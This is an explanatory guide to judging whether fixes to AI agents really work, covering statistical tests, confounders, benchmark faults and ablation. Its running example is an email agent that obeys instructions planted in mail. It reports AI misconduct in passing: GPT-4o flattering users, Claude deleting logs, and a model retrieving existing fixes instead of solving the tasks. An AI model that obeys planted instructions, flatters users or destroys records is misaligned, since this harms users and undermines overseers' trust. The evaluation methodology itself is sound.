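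Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. For a rough estimate, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. If the 500 tasks came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1.9 times as large, and the interval would widen from 2–8 points to about 1–9. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles pairing, grouping and repeated runs.

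### Which tasks the claim covers

The right margin of error depends on whether the developer wants to make a claim about these 500 tasks or about all tasks like them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) draws this distinction in AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

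In the example, the variance per task is 0.1275. If 7.5% of results change whenever either version runs twice, N is about 0.075 and D is the remaining 0.0525. For an observed gain of 5 points, the 95% intervals are then:

| Runs of each version per task | Gain on these 500 tasks | Gain on all similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 to 7.4 | 1.9 to 8.1 |
| 5 | 3.9 to 6.1 | 2.7 to 7.3 |
| Unlimited | exactly 5 | 3.0 to 7.0 |

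With unlimited runs, nothing remains uncertain about these 500 tasks, but a different 500 might include more tasks that the fix helps, or fewer.

The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a conclusion. Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks, and NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, says that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also says that the usual formula, the standard deviation across questions divided by √n, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The formula is valid for generalized accuracy. Keller and colleagues obtain narrower intervals with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate a capability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question but require more assumptions about the data.

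Showing that a fix worked usually requires measuring generalized accuracy. The email company wants its agent to ignore planted instructions in next month's mail, and the 100 test mailboxes matter only as a sample of that mail. Benchmark accuracy is enough when the system just needs to handle a set list of cases. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. Another example is a contract that names 50 forms an agent must fill in correctly.

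### Rare failures

A paired comparison is weak when failures are rare, because few tasks can change. If the old version fails in 2% of runs, 100 runs contain about two failures, and even a perfect fix cannot produce the six changed tasks that McNemar's test needs. Developers may therefore look for a clean record instead. But if each run fails independently with probability p, the unchanged system has its own chance of a clean record:

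chance of n clean runs = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure rate without a fix | Chance that 100 runs are clean | Clean runs needed to bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 2% | 13% | 149 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |

If a system fails in 2% of runs, a fix that does nothing will still show no failures in 100 runs about one time in eight. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of robot skills, shows that requiring zero failures can also be too strict. Each skill had to complete 100 episodes without a safety abort. Five skills succeeded in at least 95% of episodes but failed the test because of one to four aborts. Four of these then ran on 300 new layouts. Two aborted in 3–4% of episodes, one in about 1%, and the fourth almost never, so the fourth had probably failed the test through bad luck.

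The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate when no test run fails. After n clean runs, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n, which comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p. After 100 clean runs, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%, and after 520, below about 0.6%. This limit describes only the new version, so if the old version failed in 2% of runs, a limit of 3% doesn't show that the new version fails less often.

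The old failure rate is uncertain too. Two failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. At the lower end, the unchanged system would show no failures in about four out of five sets of 100 runs. A larger baseline reduces this uncertainty, but the number of runs needed grows quickly. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% requires about 4,670 prompts for each version, using unpaired samples and a two-sided 5% test.

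The strength of evidence needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who regards an unsafe release as a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who initially thinks failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are equally likely. The regulator would need 915 runs without a failure to act as if the lower rate were true.

Testing takes fewer runs if the test cases make the old version fail more often. Suppose the email agent obeys planted orders in 2% of ordinary mailboxes but in 20% of those with a long chain of forwarded messages. An unfixed agent would then have less than a 5% chance of passing 14 runs in a row on mailboxes with long chains. The 20% should come from fresh runs, like any baseline, and the result applies only to that kind of mailbox. If human testers adapt each attack to the agent's last reply, the whole series counts as one trial, because its steps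 are not independent.

### Choosing among several fixes

Developers often try several fixes and keep the one with the best result. Suppose they test five useless fixes, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 20 fixes, it is 64%. Comparing every fix with the same run of the old version means the tests are not fully independent, which usually makes the chance somewhat smaller.

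The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the five candidates has to pass at the 1% level. Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/5, the next smallest with 5%/4 and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, Bonferroni accepts one candidate and Holm accepts two. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI answers, combines Holm's method with McNemar's test.

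These corrections require the developer to know the number of tests in advance, but some agents now propose and test changes to themselves with no set stopping point. In *PACE* (Shawn, 2026), small models repeatedly edited their own prompts and kept every edit that raised the score on 40 problems. One edit truly helped, but 30–42% of the edits they kept did not improve results on 120 fresh problems. With a paired test, the models kept only the helpful edit.

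Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, are less confident in such tests. The 5% level of McNemar's test holds for one candidate chosen beforehand and tested on fresh tasks, but not if the developer first picks the best of several candidates or reuses the same tasks in every round. In their experiments, a strict McNemar's test also rejected so many good edits that, on one task, the models ended 7 to 12 points lower than models that kept every apparent improvement.

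The two studies are compatible if choosing a fix and claiming that it worked are separate decisions. A developer can use a lenient standard to choose a fix, since rejecting a good one is also a mistake. To claim that the fix worked, the developer then needs to compare the old version with the chosen one on tasks that played no part in the choice. This final comparison tests only one candidate, so it needs no correction for the others. Later sections use such held-out tasks to see how broadly a fix works, but here they only provide a fair score for the chosen version.

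The reported gain can be far too high unless the old and new systems are both scored on tasks that played no part in choosing the fix. Hu and Tang studied GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, on a task of sorting bank customers' questions. When GEPA had 16 tasks to choose prompts by, the gain was 18.8 points by its own scores but only 1.2 on 600 unused tasks. In the self-editing experiments, scoring the first and latest prompts on 64 unused tasks eliminated the exaggeration on average. Individual estimates were still off by about six points, so a developer who expects a gain of a few points needs several hundred unused tasks.

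### Criteria set in advance

A developer who defines success after seeing the results can nearly always find a way to claim it. The plan should therefore state the tasks, the number of runs, the grader, the number of candidates, the treatment of crashed runs and the smallest gain worth having before the new version's scores are known. In the 500-task example, the interval of 2 to 8 points would be enough if the plan required any improvement, but not if it required a gain of at least three points.

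The plan also has to specify when testing stops. Someone who checks after every 50 tasks and stops at the first significant result has many chances to get a false alarm. Shawn avoids this with a betting score that starts at 1. On every task where the versions disagree, he multiplies the score by 1.5 if the new version wins and by 0.5 if it loses. If the new version is no better, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks. Eight wins in a row at the start would take the score past 20, and 45 wins and 20 losses in any order would leave it at about 80.

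A non-significant difference does not prove that a fix left other abilities intact. Kaplan reports how large a change could have gone undetected, using the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Suppose the email agent attempts 400 ordinary tasks, such as paying invoices, and the new prompt fixes six and breaks eight. The success rate changes by −0.5 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 1.0, so the developer can reasonably rule out a loss of more than two points. If even a one-point loss would be unacceptable, the test was too small. Kaplan's own set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points.

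### Effects outside the tasks used

None of these formulas cover kinds of tasks that the test left out, such as the calendar invitations in the email example, and running more tasks of the kinds already tested does not help.

Tests can differ a lot from ordinary use. Kaur compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur had no data on those.

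A comparison's result also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The questions tested whether the model would seek more resources or influence than its task required. When both models reasoned before answering, their scores differed by about one point, well within the noise. When they answered without reasoning, the model trained on mostly harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often than the other.

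## When other things changed between the two evaluations

A side-by-side run keeps everything except the fix the same. Often, though, a developer has only one score from before the fix and another from weeks later. In between, somebody may have repaired faulty tasks, moved the tests to bigger machines or made other changes to the system. Each of these is a possible confounder, meaning something other than the fix that differs between the two evaluations and affects the score.

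### Campbell's nine rival explanations

In the article that examines the Connecticut speeding crackdown, Campbell lists nine ways in which a before-and-after difference can arise without any effect from the reform. All nine have counterparts in AI evaluation:

| Campbell's term | Meaning | Example from AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| History | Something else happens between the measurements | A website that the agent uses becomes faster |
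| Maturation | The subjects change by themselves over time | An agent with a memory collects notes about its users |
| Instability | The measure fluctuates | Identical runs differ by several points |
| Testing | The first measurement affects the second | The tasks of the first test end up in the model's training data |
| Instrumentation | The instrument or the observer changes | The second evaluation uses a more lenient grader |
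| Regression | Somebody picked the case for its extreme score | The developer acts after an unusually bad run |
| Selection | The compared groups differ from the start | The repaired agents had easier work than the others |
| Mortality | Cases drop out unevenly | The second report leaves out tasks that ran out of time |
| Selection with maturation | Different groups also develop at different speeds | One agent's model gets monthly updates and the other's does not |

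Repeated runs address instability, and a fresh baseline addresses regression to the mean. Campbell points out that tests of statistical significance are relevant only to instability, so even a p-value of 0.001 for the difference between two scores doesn't rule out the other eight explanations.

He thought an alternative explanation should count against a result only if it is plausible, and that evaluators should check the plausible ones. For Connecticut, he suggested checking weather records and seat belt sales. An AI developer can check the supplier's release notes, the test software's change log and the number of tasks that crashed.

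The test is especially likely to change after a weak result, because the people who repair the system tend to improve the test too. Campbell describes what happened when Orlando Wilson reorganised the Chicago police. Recorded thefts of less than $50 rose strikingly, while recorded homicides hardly changed. Wilson had also reformed the record-keeping, and had predicted the rise. Campbell advises keeping a partly imperfect measure if possible, because switching to a better one makes the old figures useless for comparison. AI developers seldom have to choose between a better test and a valid comparison, because they can usually run the new test on the old system.

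### Repaired tasks and new graders

Some failures come from errors in the test. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of mathematics problems, are invalid. After the questions were revised, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place, although nobody had changed the model.

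Repairs do not help all systems equally. Write q for the share of faulty tasks, v for a system's pass rate on the valid tasks and w for its pass rate on the faulty ones. Removing the faulty tasks raises the score from (1 − q) × v + q × w to v:

rise = q × (v − w)

If 5% of the tasks are faulty and every system passes 10% of those, repairing them adds 4.4 points to the score of a system that passes 98% of the valid tasks, but only 2.5 points to the score of one that passes 60%. Part of the gap between an old and a new version can therefore appear or disappear when the tasks are repaired.

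Other faults make a test too easy. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 public programming tasks, and estimates that about 30% are broken. In some, the tests require details that are missing from the instructions, so correct programs fail. In others, the tests check too little, so incomplete programs pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark.

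A team that inspects only failed tasks will find the tests that are too strict and miss those that are too lax, so its repairs will raise the score. It should also examine tasks that the system passed. For large benchmarks, Truong and colleagues use the results of many models to choose questions for experts to inspect. They flag a question if models with high total scores do worse on it than models with low ones. Across nine benchmarks, experts found clear flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. The method assumes that the benchmark mainly measures one ability, and it can also flag a sound question about something unusual.

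Replacing or adding tasks can make a system appear to have changed a lot. On 12 April 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up, announced that the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof that its developer, Anthropic, had weakened the model. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier result came from six tasks and the later one from 30. He calculated that the score on the six shared tasks had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be noise. His 87.6% and BridgeMind's 83.3% should describe the same six tasks, so he and BridgeMind probably scored them differently, but the drop on the shared tasks is small on either scale.

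Graders can also mark correct answers wrong. One benchmark expected "$5" and rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00", according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025). Prompting the system to write "$5", or making the grader more lenient, would raise the system's score without improving its arithmetic.

How an evaluator scores refusals can matter even more. Claude Fable 5 declines some scientific questions for safety reasons, and the testing company Vals AI let another Claude model answer those. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% this way on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The company's overall index, which covers all of its tests, fell by only about 0.2 points, so a developer who looked only at the index could miss the effect of the new scoring rule.

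A changed grader is the easiest of these confounders to remove. If the developer saved the outputs of the first evaluation, the new grader can score them again without anyone rerunning the old system.

### Hardware, tools and silent updates

Limits on memory and processing power can change a score by as much as many fixes do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared one Claude model's results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, at six settings of these limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than at the strictest setting, where the test software immediately stopped any attempt that exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources.

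Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than noise would explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The agents could install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory, which made the benchmark easier. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points.

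Hardware can also change which fix looks best. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models start by installing a full set of data-science tools and run out of memory under tight limits, while others write the mathematical code themselves. A prompt that encouraged models to write their own code might help a lot on a small machine but not on a large one. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of differences below 3 points on such benchmarks until the settings are documented and matched. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of busy servers, but they didn't measure how much.

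Time limits and reasoning effort also have to match. An agent that reasons for longer usually does better work, but it also runs out of time more often. If the first evaluation used medium effort and the second used high effort, the developer cannot credit a new prompt with the whole gain.

Access to tools can have a larger effect than any of this. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, audited attempts at SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of deriving it. When Cursor sealed the code's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A developer who added such restrictions between two evaluations could improve an agent by ten points and still see its score drop.

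Suppliers also change models without renaming them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. The company had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it beforehand, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI began rolling it back on 28 April. Anyone who tested ChatGPT on 23 April and again on 26 April tested two different models under the same name.

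A supplier's servers can also change without notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault that, from 5 August 2025, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made the fault worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their later requests tended to go there too, so two people who tested the model on the same day could have got quite different results.

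A developer can detect such changes by regularly running a fixed set of tasks on an untouched copy of the old system. If its score jumps in the second week of May, something outside the fix changed that week, even if no supplier announced it.

### Testing both systems on both tests

Suppose a developer improves an agent and also replaces the tasks, and the score rises from 62% to 74%. Two more runs separate the effects:

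| | Old tasks | New tasks | Effect of the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 62% | 70% | +8 |
| New system | 65% | 74% | +9 |
| Effect of the fix | +3 | +4 | |

The fix accounts for only 3 or 4 of the 12 points, and the easier tasks account for the rest. The answer depends on the tasks because the two changes interact slightly:

interaction = 74 − 70 − 65 + 62 = 1

With a few hundred tasks, a one-point difference could easily be due to chance. A large interaction would mean the fix helps much more with one set of tasks than with the other, and the developer would have to find out why.

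If the new tasks resemble the agent's real work more closely, the developer should report the 4 points. Getting that figure takes only one extra run, with the old system on the new tasks. Running the new system on the old tasks is useful mainly for detecting an interaction. "New tasks" here can include everything that changed in the test, such as the grader and the hardware. The developer does not need to separate these changes, as long as both systems take the complete new test.

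METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this design when it changed both its tasks and its test software. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expansion from 170 to 228 tasks and a move from METR's own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. METR ran three unchanged models in all four combinations. Their time horizons, in minutes, were:

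| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, o3's time horizon fell by 16 minutes on the old tasks and rose by 3 on the new ones. These figures are very uncertain, and the first of o3's four has a 95% interval of about 49 to 171 minutes. But in a task-by-task comparison on the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them. METR concludes that the new tasks and random noise caused most of the changes, and that the software caused a small share.

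The revision also changed METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving. The estimated time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Because older models' estimates went down and newer models' went up, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. Someone who compared the two figures without knowing about the revision could conclude that progress had suddenly accelerated.

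### Three changes to Claude Code

A new test can be treated as one package, but a developer who changed several things about the system usually needs to know which of them mattered. Anthropic had this problem in spring 2026, when many users complained that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

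| Change | In effect | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning removed from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Cheaper, faster return to a session | A bug removed it again at every later turn |
| Prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter output from the new model Opus 4.7 | Worse coding |

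The first two changes overlapped by 12 days. The instruction to write less came after both had ended, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes all three changes as overlapping. The changes also affected different people. For example, someone who never left a session idle for an hour would not have encountered the bug. Together, the three changes looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

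Anthropic had tested the lower reasoning effort beforehand and found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. It considered the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, and most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. In this case, Anthropic had detected the effect in its evaluations but misjudged how much users would mind.

The bug was harder to find. The agent kept working, but it had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Code reviews and automated tests had missed the fault, and two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It calls long-idle sessions a "corner case", but the programmer Willison (2026) had 11 of them open and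 estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. An evaluation that used only short, new sessions would have missed the bug.

The third change was a prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool uses and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and tested the results on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that this instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the company removed it. The instruction and Opus 4.7 were both released on 16 April, so users could not have separated the effects of the two by comparing the product before and after that date.

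Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure combines defects, security problems and completion rates, and nobody can tell how much of the drop each of the three changes caused.

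The most detailed outside analysis covered 6,852 sessions. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, published it as a complaint on GitHub, VentureBeat reports. She estimated that the depth of the agent's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of Anthropic's three changes. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny, replied that a display change in February had stopped the program from storing the raw reasoning in users' files. Laurenzo may therefore have mistaken missing records for a drop in reasoning, which would be a case of Campbell's changed instrument. Cherny also mentioned a fourth change, from 9 February, that let the model determine how long to reason.

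Missing records can't explain everything Laurenzo found, though. The analysis also counted the agent's actions, which showed that it had begun to edit files after less research. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another explanation, that users had grown used to the agent and noticed its flaws more. This may have added to the complaints, but it can't explain the bug or the drop in Anthropic's own evaluation.

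Anthropic plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the same version as the public, and it will gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. A gradual release also creates a comparison group, because some users still have the old version on the same day.

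### Ablation and combinations of changes

Removing one change at a time to see what each contributes is called ablation. It answers a narrower question than people often assume. Suppose the developer of the email agent adds a sentence to the prompt and also a filter that deletes suspicious text from attachments. The agent then fails in these numbers of mailboxes out of 100:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
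|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 30 | 15 |
| With the sentence | 18 | 12 |

Together, the changes prevent 18 failures. Removing only the sentence brings back 3, and removing only the filter brings back 6. These account for only 9 of the 18 because the sentence and the filter prevent many of the same failures. If they prevented exactly the same failures, removing either one alone would bring back none. A developer who concluded that both were useless and removed both would get all the failures back.

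The figures are different again when each change is added alone. The sentence then prevents 12 failures and the filter 15. To divide the improvement fairly, the developer can average each change's effect without the other and with it. This attributes (12 + 3) / 2 = 7.5 prevented failures to the sentence and (15 + 6) / 2 = 10.5 to the filter, which add up to 18.

Testing every combination of k changes takes 2ᵏ versions, or 8 versions for three changes and 1,024 for ten. This requires fewer runs than it might seem, because each run provides information about every change. With three changes and 100 mailboxes per version, each change is present in 400 of the 800 runs and absent from the other 400, so the developer can estimate all three average effects from the same runs.

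Testing half the versions can be enough if interactions are small. For changes A, B and C, the developer can test A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. The average result of the two versions with A, minus the average result of the two without it, estimates A's effect. But if B and C interact, the estimate also includes their interaction, and the developer cannot separate it from A's effect.

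Interactions between changes can cause serious faults in deployed systems. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and better use of memory and fresh data. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination may have made the model flatter users by weakening the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, but none of its release tests measured flattery, so running those tests on every combination of changes would not have revealed the problem.

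A fix can also remove something that was hiding another fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most likely next fragment of text, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers corrected what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround. Anthropic explains that this exposed a second bug, which the workaround had also been hiding, in a fast method for finding the most likely fragments. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results. A test of the correction with the workaround still in place would have shown no problem.

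If nobody knows which of many changes made the system perform worse, the developer can run the same evaluation on every saved version. A binary search is quicker when one change caused a lasting drop in performance. The developer tests the middle version, then repeats this on whichever half contains the drop, which takes about six steps for 64 versions. Each step needs enough runs to distinguish a good version from a bad one, because one mistake sends the search into the wrong half.

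In October 2025, after users had complained about its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI evaluated every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onwards, each type of hardware and two months of prompt changes. The team also removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on for some users. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that no single large cause emerged and that the prompt changes had done no harm. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and quality fell each time the agent had to summarise a long conversation and continue from the summary.

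The search still missed at least one fault. In January 2026, Fitch, a Codex user, reported a regression that had been in the program since version 0.43.0, released on 1 October. It appeared only in OpenAI's public builds, and only on computers with certain configurations. Testing every version won't reveal a fault like this if the test environment can't trigger it.

### Switching the fix off and on again

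If failures return when the developer removes a fix and stop when the developer restores it, an outside event is an unlikely explanation, because it would have had to come and go at the same times. This test is useful when the old and new versions cannot run at the same time, for example because they share one mailbox or database.

Choosing the order at random lets the developer calculate exactly how likely a result would be if the fix did nothing. Suppose the developer randomly picks three of six days to run with the fix and runs the other three without it. There are 20 ways to pick the days, so if the fix does nothing, the chance that the three days with it are the three best is 1 in 20, or 5%. With eight days, four with the fix and four without, the chance is 1 in 70. This holds even if the server is slow on some days or the tasks become easier during the week.

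The effect of the fix has to end when the developer switches it off. An agent with a memory may keep notes that it wrote under the new prompt, and the bug in Claude Code stayed active for the rest of a session after an idle hour triggered it. The developer should restore the memory and start new sessions before each switch. If the fault is dangerous, the developer should do all of this in a copy of the system that cannot reach real users or data.

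Anthropic removed each of its three changes once and did not put them back, which is weaker evidence. The default effort returned to high on 7 April, but the bug remained until 10 April. A user with long sessions might have noticed no improvement on 7 April and wrongly concluded that the effort setting had never mattered. On 23 April, Anthropic also reset every subscriber's usage limits, which could reduce complaints without improving the agent. The ablation of the prompt is better evidence, because Anthropic can repeat it.

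Somebody also has to confirm that the reversal took place. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user claimed the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user wrote a script to counteract five kinds of error, and the output improved. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script addressed all five at once, so the improvement is poor evidence about any one of them.

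### Comparing with a system that nobody changed

When the old version cannot run again, a similar system that nobody repaired can take its place. Suppose the email agent went from 30 failures to 12. The same company has a calendar agent that uses the same model and faces the same kinds of planted orders, and it went from 28 failures to 15 without any fix. The method called difference in differences subtracts one change from the other:

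effect of the fix = (30 − 12) − (28 − 15) = 5 fewer failures

The calculation assumes that, without the fix, the email agent's failures would have fallen by as much as the calendar agent's did. Nobody can observe this directly, but earlier results can support or weaken the assumption. If the two agents' scores rose and fell together over the previous five evaluations, the agents probably reacted similarly to the latest change in the model or the tasks.

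In Campbell's example, pupils who take Latin may gain more English vocabulary than pupils who don't, but they may have been learning words faster anyway. Scores from several earlier years would show this. In AI, the agent that gets a fix is often the one that also gets the most attention, including frequent small improvements to its prompts and tools, so a neglected agent is a poor comparison.

The assumption also depends on whether the change is measured as a number or a proportion. If the calendar agent had gone from 10 failures to 5, we might have expected the email agent to lose 5 failures as well, leaving 25, or to lose half, leaving 15. The fix would have prevented 13 failures in the first case and only 3 in the second. Choosing a comparison system with a similar starting score largely avoids this problem, but that score should come from a fresh run, so that regression to the mean does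 not distort it. The estimate is also noisier than a direct comparison because it combines four scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimate has a standard deviation of 6, compared with 4.2 for the difference between two scores.

A comparison system can also help locate a fault. Anthropic sells the same models through a programming interface that does not use Claude Code's prompts and session handling. Anthropic writes that it could quickly confirm the interface was unaffected, which suggested that the fault was in Claude Code rather than the models.

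### When the old version no longer exists

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A developer who has lost the old system can still draw some conclusions, depending on what survives:

- If the old outputs survive, the new grader can score them, which removes any difference in grading.
- If the old tasks and test environment survive, the new system can attempt them. In the two-by-two example this gives 65% against the recorded 62%. The recorded score may still be too low if it was the one that triggered the fix.
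- If only the old model is gone, the developer can remove the fix from the current system. This measures what the fix contributes now, with the new model, which is often the more useful question.
- If some tasks are the same in both evaluations, the developer can compare the results on those tasks alone, as Calcraft did with BridgeBench.

The developer can also work out the most that each other change could have added to the score. Replacing 5% of the tasks cannot raise a score by more than five points, so it cannot by itself explain a gain of 12. If the machines changed too, and the effect of memory was as large as the 6 points on Terminal-Bench, the two changes together could explain up to 11 of the 12 points. The developer would then have little evidence that the fix did anything.

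Even if the developer can do none of this, it can still test whether the current system is good enough. If the system rarely fails in a large new evaluation, that is a reason to use it, whatever caused the improvement, but not a reason to apply the same fix to other systems.

Keeping the right records prevents most of these problems. The developer should save the exact model version, or the weights if it has them, along with the full prompts, tool definitions, feature flag settings and the contents of any memory. It should also record the test's tasks, grader, reasoning effort, sampling settings, time limits and hardware. For memory and processing power, Anthropic advises specifying both the amount guaranteed to each task and the higher amount at which the software stops the task, because both affect the score.

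The archive should also include the output and result of every run and a dated list of changes to the system, the test and the logging. Laurenzo's analysis had no full baseline because the logs from January, when the agent still worked as expected, were gone. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports that Claude itself had deleted them.

When a supplier announces that it will withdraw a model, the developer should run the old system on the new tasks while that is still possible, rather than rely on records alone. METR did this with GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview. It tested both on its new tasks with the old software before they were withdrawn, so their results differ from the rest only in the software.

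## Whether the fix reaches beyond the cases that exposed the fault

A side-by-side comparison can show that a fix improved results on a set of tasks, but it doesn't show that the fault is gone if those tasks helped shape the fix. Developers usually design a fix by looking at failures, and a change can remove those particular failures without improving much else.

In the extreme case, the developer of the email agent could block the outside addresses in the 30 failed mailboxes, which would leave the agent as easy to fool as before. Few developers would do this on purpose, but milder versions are common. Someone who reads the failed cases writes a prompt about attachments, because every planted order in the test was in one. Someone who trains the model on examples of good behaviour writes examples that look like the test. A program that keeps the best-scoring prompt also keeps wording that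 happens to suit these tasks.

A fix can depend on accidental features of the sample, such as a phrase that several planted orders share. It can also cover only one kind of situation in which the fault appears. Testing on new tasks from the same source reveals the first problem but not the second, because those tasks all come from that one kind of situation.

### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

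Suppose the developer runs the old and the new prompt side by side on four sets of 100 mailboxes and counts the failures:

| Test | Example | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cases | The original mailboxes | 30 | 12 |
| Reworded cases | The same mailboxes with the planted orders rephrased | 29 | 13 |
| New cases of the same kind | Other senders and other orders, again in attachments | 28 | 15 |
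| Different situations with the same fault | Orders in calendar invitations and on web pages | 31 | 30 |
| Real use | Next month's mail | unknown | unknown |

The new sentence works on attachments that the developer had never seen, so it does more than fit the sample. Elsewhere it does almost nothing. If 40% of the planted orders in real mail arrive in attachments and the rest arrive in other ways, the expected benefit is:

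effect in use = 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 1 = 5.8 fewer failures per 100 planted orders

The original mailboxes suggested 18, and new mailboxes of the same kind suggested 13.

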